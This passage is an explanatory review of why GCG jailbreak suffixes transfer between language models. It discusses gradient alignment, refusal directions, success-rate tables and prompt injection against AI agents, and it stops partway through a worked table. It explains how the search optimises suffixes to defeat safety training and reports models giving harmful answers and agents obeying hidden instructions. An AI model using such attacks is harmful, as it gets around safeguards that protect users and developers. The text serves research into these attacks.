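# Does shared geometry explain why jailbreak suffixes transfer between language models?

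## What is a transferable jailbreak suffix, and what would a geometric explanation have to show?

An adversarial suffix is a string of text, usually nonsense to a human reader, that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request to make a language model answer when it would otherwise refuse. An automated search finds these strings by testing changes on a model whose internals the attacker can inspect. Some of the strings also work on models from other developers that were not used in the search. Researchers call this transfer, and it is puzzling because one would expect a string tuned to the quirks of one model to be useless on another.

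Language models turn text into long lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as a point or an arrow in space, with directions, angles and distances. In a geometric explanation, suffixes transfer because two models share some of these directions, angles or distances. If that is right, developers could work out which models share a weakness without trying every suffix on every model.

### Refusal, suffixes and transfer

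During pre-training, a chat model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus that includes harmful material. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, and one part of it, safety training, teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Some developers do this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example refusals. Others use preference optimisation, which trains the model on judgements about which of several responses is better. The choice seems to have a large effect on how well models resist jailbreak suffixes. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found that models trained only with supervised fine-tuning often refuse plain harmful requests but are easily jailbroken by suffixes, while preference-optimised models resist suffixes much better.

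A jailbreak is any input that gets past safety training. People write many jailbreaks by hand, wrapping a request in role-play or translating it into a rare language. Suffixes are easier to study because they leave the request itself unchanged, so a researcher can compare the model's responses with and without the suffix.

Finding a suffix normally takes white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers it learnt in training) and can calculate how a change to the input affects the output. When a company keeps its weights private, attackers can instead optimise the suffix on an open model, the source model, and then send it to the closed one, the target model. Success counts as transfer only if the target was not used in the search. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), which studied the same method against image classifiers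 and malware detectors, calls the source model a surrogate. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) brought the problem to wide attention by showing that suffixes from small open models drew harmful answers from ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, though at very different attack success rates (the share of harmful requests for which the attack yields a response judged harmful).

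Universality is a separate property. A suffix is universal if it works on many different requests to the same model. The two properties are easy to confuse, partly because Zou and colleagues sought both at once, fitting a single suffix to a batch of requests on several models. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, call both "transfer", distinguishing intra-model from inter-model transfer. But the causes may differ. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) compared 350 suffixes on 30 harmful instructions and found that the more universal ones dominated more of the model's attention, the mechanism by which one part of a text influences another. That explanation involves only one model. The two properties also do not always occur together. Meade and colleagues found that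 most suffixes fitted to fine-tuned models carried over to new kinds of request on those same models, while suffixes from two open models without preference optimisation, Vicuna and Guanaco, had no measurable effect on Meta's preference-optimised Llama2-7B-Chat.

### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. For example, "unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful". Model families split text differently, and Zou and colleagues saw suffixes transfer even to models that represent the same string with completely different tokens. Transfer therefore cannot simply be a result of the models receiving the same token sequence.

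The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learnt in training. In a toy model with three numbers per token, "cat" might be (0.9, 0.1, 0.3), "dog" (0.8, 0.2, 0.3) and "treaty" (−0.5, 0.7, 0.0). "Cat" and "dog" are close together, and "treaty" is far from both. Real models use hundreds or thousands of numbers per token.

These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them. Attention adds information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes each token's list separately and adds the result. If a token's list is (1, 2), attention adds (0.5, −1) and the MLP adds (0, 0.5), then the next layer receives (1.5, 1.5). A token's list at a given layer is called its activation. Because attention adds information from earlier tokens, "bank" has different activations after "river" and after "savings", although its embedding is the same.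 For refusal, the interesting activations are the last ones before the response begins, because the model computes its first word from them.

Comparing two such lists usually means comparing their directions. Cosine similarity multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two arrows. It is 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point the same way, 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles, and −1 for exact opposites. Whether a value is high depends on the number of dimensions. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) derives the typical size of the cosine for a randomly rotated direction in H dimensions, which is roughly the square root of 2/(πH). With 4,096 dimensions this is about 0.012, so a cosine of 0.2 between two models' vectors would look small but be far larger than expected by chance.

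### How the search works

The standard method for finding these suffixes is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced. It looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its response by agreeing to the request, on the reasoning that a model that starts this way will probably go on to comply. The search minimizes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the compliant opening. The loss is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.7 when it is 50%.

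A gradient lists how steeply the loss changes with each input number. For the function x² + 3y at the point x = 1, y = 0, the gradient is (2, 3), so a small increase in x raises the function by about twice as much, and a small increase in y raises it by three times as much. The gradient is nearly all an attacker needs against an image classifier, because pixels can shift by tiny amounts along the slope. Tokens can't shift this way, because there is no token a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog".

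GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps. It estimates the effect of every possible swap by calculating slopes as if tokens could blend into one another. Then it runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted swaps and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. Suppose the current loss is 3.0 and the gradient ranks token P above token Q. If running the model gives a loss of 3.2 with P and 2.6 with Q, GCG chooses Q. After many rounds, the suffix reflects how the source model responds to whole tokens and is only loosely related to any single gradient. Zou and colleagues describe the gradients as very noisy.

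The loss has no term for refusal or for any model outside the search, so any effect a suffix has on the internal signs of refusal, or on a target model, is a by-product. Zou and colleagues found that success on target models rose during the search and later fell while the loss on the source models levelled off, a sign that the suffix had begun to fit peculiarities of the source models.

### Three versions of the geometric account

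The oldest version concerns input gradients and comes from research on classifiers. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, estimated that the harmful changes to an input fill a space of about 25 dimensions, and argued that bigger spaces of this kind are more likely to intersect between models. Demontis and colleagues worked with slopes instead. Let an attacker move the input a short distance ε in the direction that raises the source model's loss fastest (with a classifier, the attacker wants the loss to go up). To a first approximation, the target's loss then rises by

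ε × (length of the target's gradient) × (cosine similarity of the two models' gradients).

With ε = 0.1, a target gradient of length 5 and a cosine of 0.6, the rise is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for an attacker who could use the target's own gradient. The cosine is the gradient alignment; when it is zero the attack has no effect on the target, and when it is negative the attack has the opposite effect. Demontis and colleagues find that the variance of the source model's loss also matters, because a jagged loss surface can trap the search in a local optimum that exists only in that model.

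A more recent version uses the refusal direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found this direction in each of 13 open chat models by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful prompts. Adding the direction to a model's activations induces refusal, and removing it suppresses refusal. Ball and colleagues use it to split a suffix's effect into two parts. The suffix push is how far the suffix moves a prompt's activation against the refusal direction, and the orthogonal shift is how far it moves the activation at right angles to that direction. In a two-dimensional toy model with refusal direction (1, 0), a suffix that moves a request from (4, 2) to (1.5, 3) has a push of 2.5 and an orthogonal shift of 1. On this account, a suffix transfers if it also produces a large enough push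 in the target model.

Two models' refusal directions are in different spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions, so the cosine between them may be undefined. The models can still be alike in that each has a direction that governs refusal, and the same text may push each model against its own direction. A model may also have more than one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of refusals and found them geometrically distinct, although the directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for other refusals, such as refusals over missing information.

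The broadest version concerns how models represent inputs in general, not just refusal. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, suppose that a jailbreak exploits a flaw in how a model represents its input, so two models that represent inputs alike will share the flaw. To measure this similarity, they take many harmless prompts, list the prompts with the closest activations to each one in models A and B, and compute how much the two lists overlap. If a question about bread is nearest to questions about cake and pizza in A, and to questions about cake and yeast in B, the lists share one of three distinct neighbours. Rotating or rescaling either space leaves the score unchanged, so the models' coordinates don't need to match. Using harmless prompts keeps the measure independent of refusal.

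All three versions could be true at once. Models with similar representations might well also respond similarly to small changes in the input, and a suffix might work on both models by pushing each away from refusal.

### Tests for an explanation

A geometric explanation should make it possible to predict which suffixes will transfer, and to which models, before anyone tries them. Versions of the explanation differ in how specific those predictions can be. Representation similarity is one number per pair of models, so it cannot by itself distinguish the suffixes that transfer between two given models from those that don't. Angell and colleagues use it alongside a measure of how strongly the jailbreak works on the source model. Suffix push has a value for every combination of request, suffix and model, but measuring it in the target model requires that model's activations, and anyone who has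 those could test the suffix directly.

A geometric explanation has to account for failed transfers as well as successful ones. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes did not transfer reliably between Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat in either direction, although these are two sizes of the same model and presumably have similar internals. But even suffixes optimised directly on the 13B model raised attack success by only 4 percentage points on average. A failed transfer may therefore mean that the two models differ, or that the target resists this kind of attack from any source, and distinguishing these requires attacking the target directly. Outsiders can't make that comparison on closed models, where hidden filters or patches may also be blocking the suffixes. The same caution applies to recent results such as those in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*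 (2026), where suffixes built to hijack AI agents remained somewhat effective within the Qwen family but succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Transfer can also be mostly one-way. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Alibaba's Qwen models than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2. Gradient alignment and representation similarity are the same from model A to model B as from B to A, so neither can explain this pattern alone. An explanation based on either one also needs a factor that can change when the source and target are swapped, such as the length of the target's gradient or the strength of the suffix on its source. An explanation based on refusal can account for the pattern more easily, since every model has its own refusal direction and its own threshold for refusing.

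Even a strong correlation between geometry and transfer could come from a common cause. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses, which Zou and colleagues suggest helps explain why suffixes from Vicuna did well on OpenAI's models. Such training might give two models similar representations and, separately, the same weakness. Researchers therefore have to change the geometry and see whether transfer changes with it. Angell and colleagues train a source model to imitate the target's harmless responses, which makes their representations more similar. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, train a model to represent harmful requests differently from another model. Ball and colleagues alter the suffix search to favour suffixes that push the prompt's representation further. None of these interventions changes only the geometry. For example, a model that imitates another's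 responses also picks up its habits of speech.

Finally, a geometric explanation has to show how a suffix fitted to model A affects model B when only text passes between them. Gupta and colleagues distinguish data-space attacks, which change the input that every model reads, from representation-space attacks, which change one model's internal vectors directly. They prove that two networks can compute identical outputs through different internal coordinates, and that every data-space attack then transfers perfectly between them. Suffix transfer therefore doesn't require matching coordinates. A geometric account has to start from the text both models read, trace how it shifts each model's internal vectors, and explain why both shifts lead to compliance.

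## How often do suffixes work on models they were not optimised against?

Published transfer rates for suffixes range from zero to nearly 100%. Much of that variation comes from the choice of target model, and a good part of the rest comes from how researchers define success.

### The 2023 result

For their transfer experiments, Zou and colleagues ran three searches. Two used Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together as source models (the number is the size in billions of weights), and the third added two sizes of Guanaco. Each search fitted one suffix to 25 harmful requests. The team then appended the suffixes to 388 new requests and sent them to commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a suffix had to carry over to new requests and to a new model at the same time. These were the attack success rates, in per cent:

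| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One suffix from Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

In the last row, a request counts as a success if at least one of four suffixes works on it (the fourth is the other three joined together). The higher figures people usually quote from this paper use this count, and they vary within the paper. The introduction gives up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a later summary gives 87.9% and 53.6%, and the detailed results give 86.6% and 46.9%. A single suffix drew harmful answers from GPT-4 for about a third of the requests. This figure is more useful for explaining transfer, because trying several suffixes raises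 the total even if none transfers especially well.

The rates also suggest that suffixes transfer more easily for some requests than for others. On GPT-4, the two single suffixes in the table worked on 34.5% and 29.1% of requests. If they had succeeded independently, at least one would have worked on about 54%. But even with all four suffixes, at least one worked on only 46.9%, so they must have tended to succeed on the same requests. An explanation based only on how similar two models are would not account for this difference between requests.

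On Claude 1, the rate rose from 2.6% to 37.6% when Guanaco was added to the source models. Perhaps Guanaco shares something with Claude that Vicuna lacks, but the comparison uses one suffix from the larger set, and repeated searches on the same source can give very different results. Meade and colleagues reran one of the 2023 experiments, optimising three suffixes on Llama2-7B-Chat. The best reached 84.6% on the requests used in the search, close to the 88% that Zou and colleagues reported. The three averaged 50%, with a standard deviation of 30 points.

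Zou and colleagues also saw success rates near 100% on several open models they had not optimised the suffixes against. Some of these models were easy to jailbreak without a suffix. Pythia-12B, for example, complied almost as often when the researchers just asked it to start its response with an affirmative phrase.

### Thirteen open models

In 2024 Meade and colleagues tested the claim of broad transfer on 13 open models, where no company could be filtering the inputs or patching the model. They ran the suffix search three times on each of the three sets of source models used for the best 2023 suffixes. They measured the gain, which is the attack success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it, and set negative gains to zero. To classify the responses as harmful or harmless, they used Llama Guard, an open model that Meta trained for this task.

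This test was in one respect easier than the one in 2023, because Meade and colleagues used the same 25 requests that they had fitted the suffixes to, so a suffix only had to carry over to a new model. Transfer was still inconsistent. Two of the three source sets produced some transfer to MPT-7B-Chat, and the sets made up only of Vicuna models produced some to Guanaco-7B. The mean gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-beta, all of which had gone through preference optimisation. Negative gains could not cancel out positive ones, so none of the suffixes can have helped on these models.

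A suffix that fails on all 25 requests could still have a true success rate of around 11%, at 95% confidence. A rate that high is unlikely given that nine suffixes all failed this way, but rare successes are still possible.

Meade and colleagues next optimised suffixes on the preference-optimised models themselves, using six models singly and three pairs, which tests whether the earlier source models were the problem. None of these nine sets gave consistent transfer either, not even between the two sizes of Llama2. When the search used both sizes at once, two of its three suffixes drew no harmful responses from either. The 4-point average gain for suffixes optimised on the 13B model itself is one extra request out of 25.

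The 7B model is more informative because suffixes optimised directly against it sometimes work, although their success looks lower and very uneven when Llama Guard is the judge. Suffixes optimised on other models gave almost no gain, even in the best result Meade and colleagues found across 21 sets of source models. General resistance to suffixes can't fully explain this failure to transfer.

Models whose safety training consisted only of supervised fine-tuning, such as Koala-7B and Saferpaca-7B, were much more vulnerable to suffixes from other models. Koala was trained to imitate the responses of larger assistants, and Saferpaca was trained on general instructions with some safety examples mixed in. Meade and colleagues regard a gain of about 20 points as substantial for transfer, since most suffixes gain 50 points or less even on the model they were optimised against.

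They also built an imitation of Llama2-7B-Chat, called DistilLlama2-7B, by fine-tuning the same base model on user conversations together with the chat model's responses. It was about as safe as the original on plain requests, giving harmful responses to 0.2% of them on average over five benchmarks, compared with none for the original. But GCG broke it within the first few steps of the search, so it had not acquired the original's resistance to suffixes. Suffixes fitted to DistilLlama2-7B were also one of the 21 source sets, and they had almost no effect on Llama2-7B-Chat. This counts against any simple rule that similar models share suffixes, and against the idea that training on another model's outputs is enough to produce transfer.

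It is less certain that preference optimisation made the difference. OpenChat-3.5-7B also resisted the suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco, without any preference optimisation. It ran with the same system message as Llama2 and Starling, an instruction to be safe and avoid harmful content, which may have helped. But the message isn't enough by itself, since DistilLlama2-7B and Saferpaca-7B were trained with it and were still easy to jailbreak. Developers who use preference optimisation may also put more work into safety generally, and comparing finished models can't separate the two effects.

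Meade and colleagues object to the claim that jailbreak suffixes work across models in general, but they don't dispute the 2023 measurements. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 and, using the original set-up, got rates similar to Zou and colleagues' on four open models. They saw little transfer to GPT-4. Most of their searches did not find a good suffix, and no set of source models produced suffixes that worked on most of the other models. They accept that suffixes that transfer to preference-optimised models may exist, and some of their searches ran out of time before finding a suffix that worked even on the source models.

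### Later models

Commercial models released since 2023 mostly continue the pattern. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to several models, with up to 15 attempts at each, and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked. GCG suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 56% to 99%. On GPT-4o they raised it from 7% to 15%, a difference small enough to be chance, and on Claude Sonnet 4 the rate was 2% with suffixes and 5% without. The two newer models' resistance was specific to transferred suffixes. Prompts that disguise the request inside another task reached 98% on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4 with up to 36 attempts.

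Results are more mixed in papers that propose improved suffix searches. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), a suffix optimised on Vicuna-7B had an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models were low. *SlotGCG* (2026) is an exception, reporting strong transfer from Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its method also chooses where in the prompt to insert the tokens, so its results may not apply to strings added only at the end. Researchers who propose an attack also have an incentive to report high success rates, so an independent test such as Luo and Han's is better evidence of how well ordinary suffixes transfer.

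Some suffixes still transfer between open models. Wertheizer and colleagues collected 2,000 GCG attacks from 20 open source models, and 36% of them worked on Mistral-7B before the researchers added their defence.

The most detailed recent figures come from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a June 2026 study from ETH Zurich. It concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something that an AI agent will read while working for someone else, such as an email. The researchers used GCG on Qwen3-4B to find tokens that make the agent follow the hidden instruction, placing them on both sides of it. Then they tried the results on seven other models without further optimisation. Single-task attacks were fitted to one situation each, and universal attacks to many situations at once. The success rates were, in per cent:

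| Model | Single-task attack | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

The transfer rates include only combinations of task and search run that had succeeded at least once on Qwen3-4B. In the full set of tests, GCG succeeded on that model only 23% to 24% of the time, so a randomly chosen search result would succeed less often on every model.

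Attacks kept a good part of their strength within the Qwen family, even on a model with almost 60 times as many weights, but lost nearly all of it outside the family. This fits the idea that related models share some internal geometry, but the Qwen models presumably also share much of their training data and methods. GPT-5 was also hard to attack by other means. Fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded even when another language model rewrote the injections using GPT-5's responses as feedback, so the low transfer rate can't be taken as a measure of how different GPT-5 is from Qwen. The study used only one source model, so it can't show whether attacks from other families would work on Qwen. The uneven transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen suggests that results depend on which model the attack was optimised on.

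It is also unclear how much these results have to do with refusal. Agents ordinarily send emails and delete files, and the attack works when the agent takes the instruction from the wrong person. GPT-5 often foiled injections by asking a clarifying question instead of refusing. A low transfer rate here is therefore weak evidence about whether models share a refusal direction, and somewhat better evidence about whether they respond to odd strings in the same way.

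One side experiment replaced the gradient-based shortlist in GCG with randomly chosen tokens, while still testing each swap on the model. On two groups of tasks, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with about 25% for the standard one. If a search can find equally good suffixes without gradients, shared gradients are less likely to explain why the suffixes transfer, at least for attacks of this type.

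Few of these results concern models released in 2026. Luo and Han tested defences on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but after their first round of tests they chose five attacks to represent the field, and GCG was not one of them.

### How counting changes the rate

Papers can report very different success rates for what looks like the same experiment. *SALSA* (2026) reports 21% for GCG on Vicuna-7B. Luo and Han report 100% for GCG on Vicuna, and 83% for plain requests with no suffix.

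Reported transfer rates depend partly on the test for success. Early work often used string matching, which counts a response as a jailbreak unless it contains a phrase from a list of typical refusals. The list that Meade and colleagues reproduce includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!". A harmful answer that mentions that something is illegal would therefore count as a refusal. The opposite error is probably more common with suffixes, which can confuse a model without making it comply. In one of their examples, Starling-7B-beta received a request for advice on stealing from a shop, followed by a suffix optimised against Starling-7B-alpha. It responded with a guide to avoiding theft, which included advice to make a shopping list. The printed part of the response contains no phrase from the list of refusals, so string matching would probably count it as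 a successful transfer.

Language models make better judges, but their errors matter most where transfer is rare. Suppose 2 attacks in 100 succeed on a resistant target, and the judge wrongly flags 5 of the failures. The measured rate is then 7%, more than three times the true one. On a target where 60 attacks succeed, a similar tendency to over-flag would barely change the result. The agent study could measure such errors because its software checked whether the email had been sent or the file had been deleted. GPT-5-mini, the judge that guided the study's rewriting attack, flagged every real success. But only 52% of the attacks it flagged on Qwen3-4B had succeeded, and only 29% of those on GPT-5. The judge's instructions were to give credit for partial progress, so a stricter judge would do better.

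Llama Guard classifies whether a response is harmful but does not check whether it is useful for the request. Wertheizer and colleagues checked flagged responses from their defended models by hand and discarded those that touched on the subject but contained nothing a person could act on.

Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. Chat models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. Zou and colleagues turned this randomness off for the OpenAI and Anthropic models. For PaLM-2 they left it on, checked eight responses to each prompt, and counted a success if any was harmful. If all requests were equally vulnerable, about a 5% chance per response would be enough to produce PaLM-2's 32% success rate. That rate therefore can't be compared directly with GPT-4's, but it still shows some effect of the suffix, since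 the requests alone had a success rate of zero.

More attempts also raise the success rate of requests with no suffix. In Luo and Han's tests, plain requests succeeded on GPT-3.5 56% of the time with 15 attempts and 67% with 80. On Vicuna, the figures were 83% and 98%. A high success rate on models like these may have little to do with the suffix, so the gain over plain requests is a better measure of transfer than the raw rate. But if plain requests already succeed 83% of the time, a suffix can add at most 17 percentage points, however well it transfers.

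The choice of requests can matter just as much. Wertheizer and colleagues' 36% success rate on Mistral-7B, before they added their defence, came from requests in AdvBench, the collection that Zou and colleagues released with GCG. The rate was 11.8% on HarmBench, a different collection, with 5 source models instead of 20. Across all five target models, the HarmBench rate was 5.3%.

A closed target may also be more than a single model. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat interface seemed to screen messages before the model saw them, while the API did not. A filter like that would stop a suffix that works on the model behind it. Zou and colleagues also sent their results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, and expected their published examples to stop working. If the same strings fail in a later test, a patch may be the reason. Meade and colleagues said little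 about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, citing hidden filters and possible patches. Tests on open models, with the same judge and the same requests for every target, are better evidence about what two models have in common.

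## Does the gradient alignment seen in image classifiers carry over to token suffixes?

Two models might share a weakness because their gradients align, meaning that the same small changes to the input hurt both. There is good evidence that this alignment affects how well attacks transfer between image classifiers. Most of the equivalent evidence for suffixes is missing, and no one seems to have published a measurement of how closely two language models' gradients align on token swaps. There are also several reasons to expect gradients to matter less for text than for images.

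### The derivation for images

The formula for transferred attacks on classifiers uses a linear approximation of the loss. If an image changes only slightly, a model's loss rises by roughly the sum of each pixel's change times that pixel's slope, which is the dot product of the change and the model's gradient. An attacker who knows the target's gradient and can move the image a distance ε raises the loss most by moving along the gradient. The loss then rises by about ε times the gradient's length.

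An attacker who has only a source model moves the same distance ε along the source's gradient, and the rise in the target's loss is multiplied by the cosine between the two gradients. If ε = 0.5, the target gradient has length 4 and the cosine is 0.3, the direct attack raises the target's loss by 0.5 × 4 = 2.0, and the transferred attack raises it by 0.5 × 4 × 0.3 = 0.6.

A two-pixel image shows why a transferred attack achieves only part of the possible gain. Suppose the source's gradient points along (1, 0) and the target's gradient is (1.2, 3.8), which has a length of about 4. The transferred attack changes the first pixel by 0.5 and gains 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. Most of the target's gradient is in the second pixel, which the attack does not change.

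The cosine is therefore the share of a direct attack's effect that remains after transfer. Whether the transferred attack succeeds depends on how much the loss has to rise before the target misclassifies the image. In the example, both attacks work if the required rise is 0.5, but only the direct attack works if it is 1.0. The derivation assumes that the slopes stay the same along the whole path, which is reasonable for short steps or for models whose loss surface is nearly flat.

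### Evidence from classifiers

Demontis and colleagues, who derived this result, tested it on classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines. The source and target models were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images. They included linear classifiers, support vector machines, small neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees), each in a simpler and a more complex version. When two models' gradients were better aligned, the attack made on the source was more similar to the attack made directly on the target, and came closer to doing the same damage. Both correlations were statistically significant. They measured alignment on the original images, before any attack, so it predicted transfer. Measuring it requires the target's gradient, which an outside attacker doesn't have.

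Two other factors mattered. The first was the size of the target's gradient. Simpler versions of a model had smaller gradients and were harder to attack. This pattern only holds within one type of model. A logistic classifier, for example, had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. The second factor was how much the source's loss at the attack point changed when Demontis and colleagues retrained the source on different data. Sources with a more variable loss gave attacks that transferred worse.

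Attacks can transfer between models without gradient alignment. Random forests have no gradient, so their alignment with another model is undefined, but attacks from other models easily fooled them on the digits. One tree checked whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that changes almost every pixel a little is likely to cross such a threshold somewhere in most trees.

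A second experiment, on Android malware, is a closer match to text. The classifiers represent each app by which features it has, such as a permission or a suspicious web address, and the attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app. These changes are discrete, as token swaps are. The main findings still held, so discrete inputs do not by themselves rule out a role for gradient alignment. But all the classifiers used the same 5,000 features, so adding one made the same change to every model's input. Language models with different tokenizers don't share a set of inputs in this way.

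Experiments that deliberately changed gradient alignment provide stronger evidence than correlations, which can have a common cause. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes 16 pairs of small networks trained on handwritten digits. The training pushed the two networks' gradients to be parallel in eight pairs and perpendicular in the other eight. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports that reducing alignment between models also reduced transfer on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. Such training may change other things about the networks too, but the large gap in the 2018 results is hard to explain if alignment plays no part.

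### Transfer between nearly orthogonal gradients

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports an older result that looks at first like a refutation. The paper compared five networks trained on ImageNet (three sizes of ResNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet). Their gradients were almost at right angles to each other, with an average cosine between 0.01 and 0.04 for each pair of networks. But when 100 photographs were altered to fool one network, the source, the other networks misclassified between 61% and 95% of them. Even an attack that took a single step along the source's gradient, as in the derivation above, fooled the other networks 75% to 93% of the time.

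These attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. They also changed the images a lot, typically by about 23 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. When Liu and colleagues cut the change to between 1.2 and 1.6, the altered images still always fooled the network they were made for, but fooled the other networks at most 16% of the time.

The size of the change partly reconciles the two findings. By the first-order formula, a change of 23 is equivalent to a direct attack of size 0.9 if the cosine is 0.04, and of size 0.2 if the cosine is 0.01. Direct attacks of about 1.2 always worked, and somewhat smaller ones might have too. A total change of only 1.2 is equivalent to a direct attack of at most 0.05, which fits the low transfer rates. The calculation is rough because slopes are unlikely to stay constant over a change as large as 23.

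Cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 still indicate some alignment. A standard input image for these networks has about 150,000 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.002. The cosines between the networks' gradients were 5 to 20 times that. Random noise of a similar size also fooled the networks on 14% to 33% of images, so some of the misclassification had nothing to do with gradients.

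Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the networks have similar decision boundaries, the borders between images that get the right label and images that don't. They moved a photograph of an anemone fish in two directions, along VGG-16's gradient and along a random line at right angles to it. The five networks began to mislabel the fish at nearly the same places. Moving the photograph backwards along the gradient, which should increase VGG-16's confidence in the right answer, also led to a wrong label sooner than moving it along the random line did. The gradient at the original photograph was therefore a poor guide to what happened further away. VGG-16 also had a small pocket of wrong answers near the original photograph that the other networks lacked, so an attack that ended there would fool only VGG-16.

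This is one photograph and one plane through a space of about 150,000 dimensions, so it illustrates the explanation without proving it. Similar boundaries would still explain transfer geometrically, but the explanation would concern the shape of the region where a model answers correctly, which gradients measured at the starting point could miss.

But when an attack on one network aimed for a particular wrong label, the other networks gave that label at most 4% of the time. When Liu and colleagues fitted the altered image to four networks at once, the fifth gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of images. So some changes must push many networks towards the same wrong answer, even though the networks' gradients are nearly orthogonal and attacks on a single network rarely find those changes.

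Suffix attacks fall somewhere between targeted and untargeted image attacks. The search optimizes for one specific compliant opening, much as a targeted attack optimizes for a particular label. But a judge then accepts any harmful answer, however it begins, which is closer to accepting any wrong label. It is therefore hard to know which of the two image results is the better guide to suffixes.

In a more recent ImageNet experiment, *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to imitate the outputs of the smaller ResNet-18. The cosine between their gradients rose from 0.043 to 0.096, and the success of attacks from the ResNet-50 on a ResNet-18 rose from 44.5% to 79.8%. This is consistent with the gradient account, since doubling the cosine doubles an attack's first-order effect on the target. But the ResNet-50's loss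 surface also became smoother, its gradients shrank by over 40%, and its attacks improved by 24 to 28 percentage points on VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, which it had not been trained to imitate. Smoothness could therefore explain much of the gain, consistent with what Demontis and colleagues found about variable sources.

### From pixels to tokens

The comparison of two language models that follows is an original derivation and does not come from a published paper. Its starting point does. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, write out the first-order effect of a token swap within one model. Replacing token a with token b moves the input by the difference between their embeddings, so

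change in loss ≈ (embedding of b − embedding of a) · (gradient at that position),

where the dot stands for the dot product. Call the result the swap's score. A negative score is good for the attacker here, because a suffix search tries to lower the loss.

Two language models' gradients, like their refusal directions, are in different spaces. If they have different numbers of entries, the cosine between them is undefined. Even if both have 4,096 entries, the cosine would be meaningless, because the tenth entry in one model has no particular relation to the tenth entry in the other. Image classifiers' gradients can be compared because the tenth pixel is the same pixel for every model.

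The score of a swap is a single number in any model, however, and two models can be compared on it if both have the two tokens in their vocabularies. Suppose model A uses two numbers per token. If token a is (1, 0), token p is (0, 1) and the gradient is (2, −1), the difference between the tokens is (−1, 1) and the score for swapping a for p is −3. Model B uses three numbers per token. If the difference between the same two tokens is (1, 0, 1) there and the gradient is (−1, 2, 0), the score is −1. Both models predict that the swap will help the attacker. Working out two more swaps in the same way might give these scores:

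| Swap | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| a to p | −3 | −1 |
| a to q | 1 | 2 |
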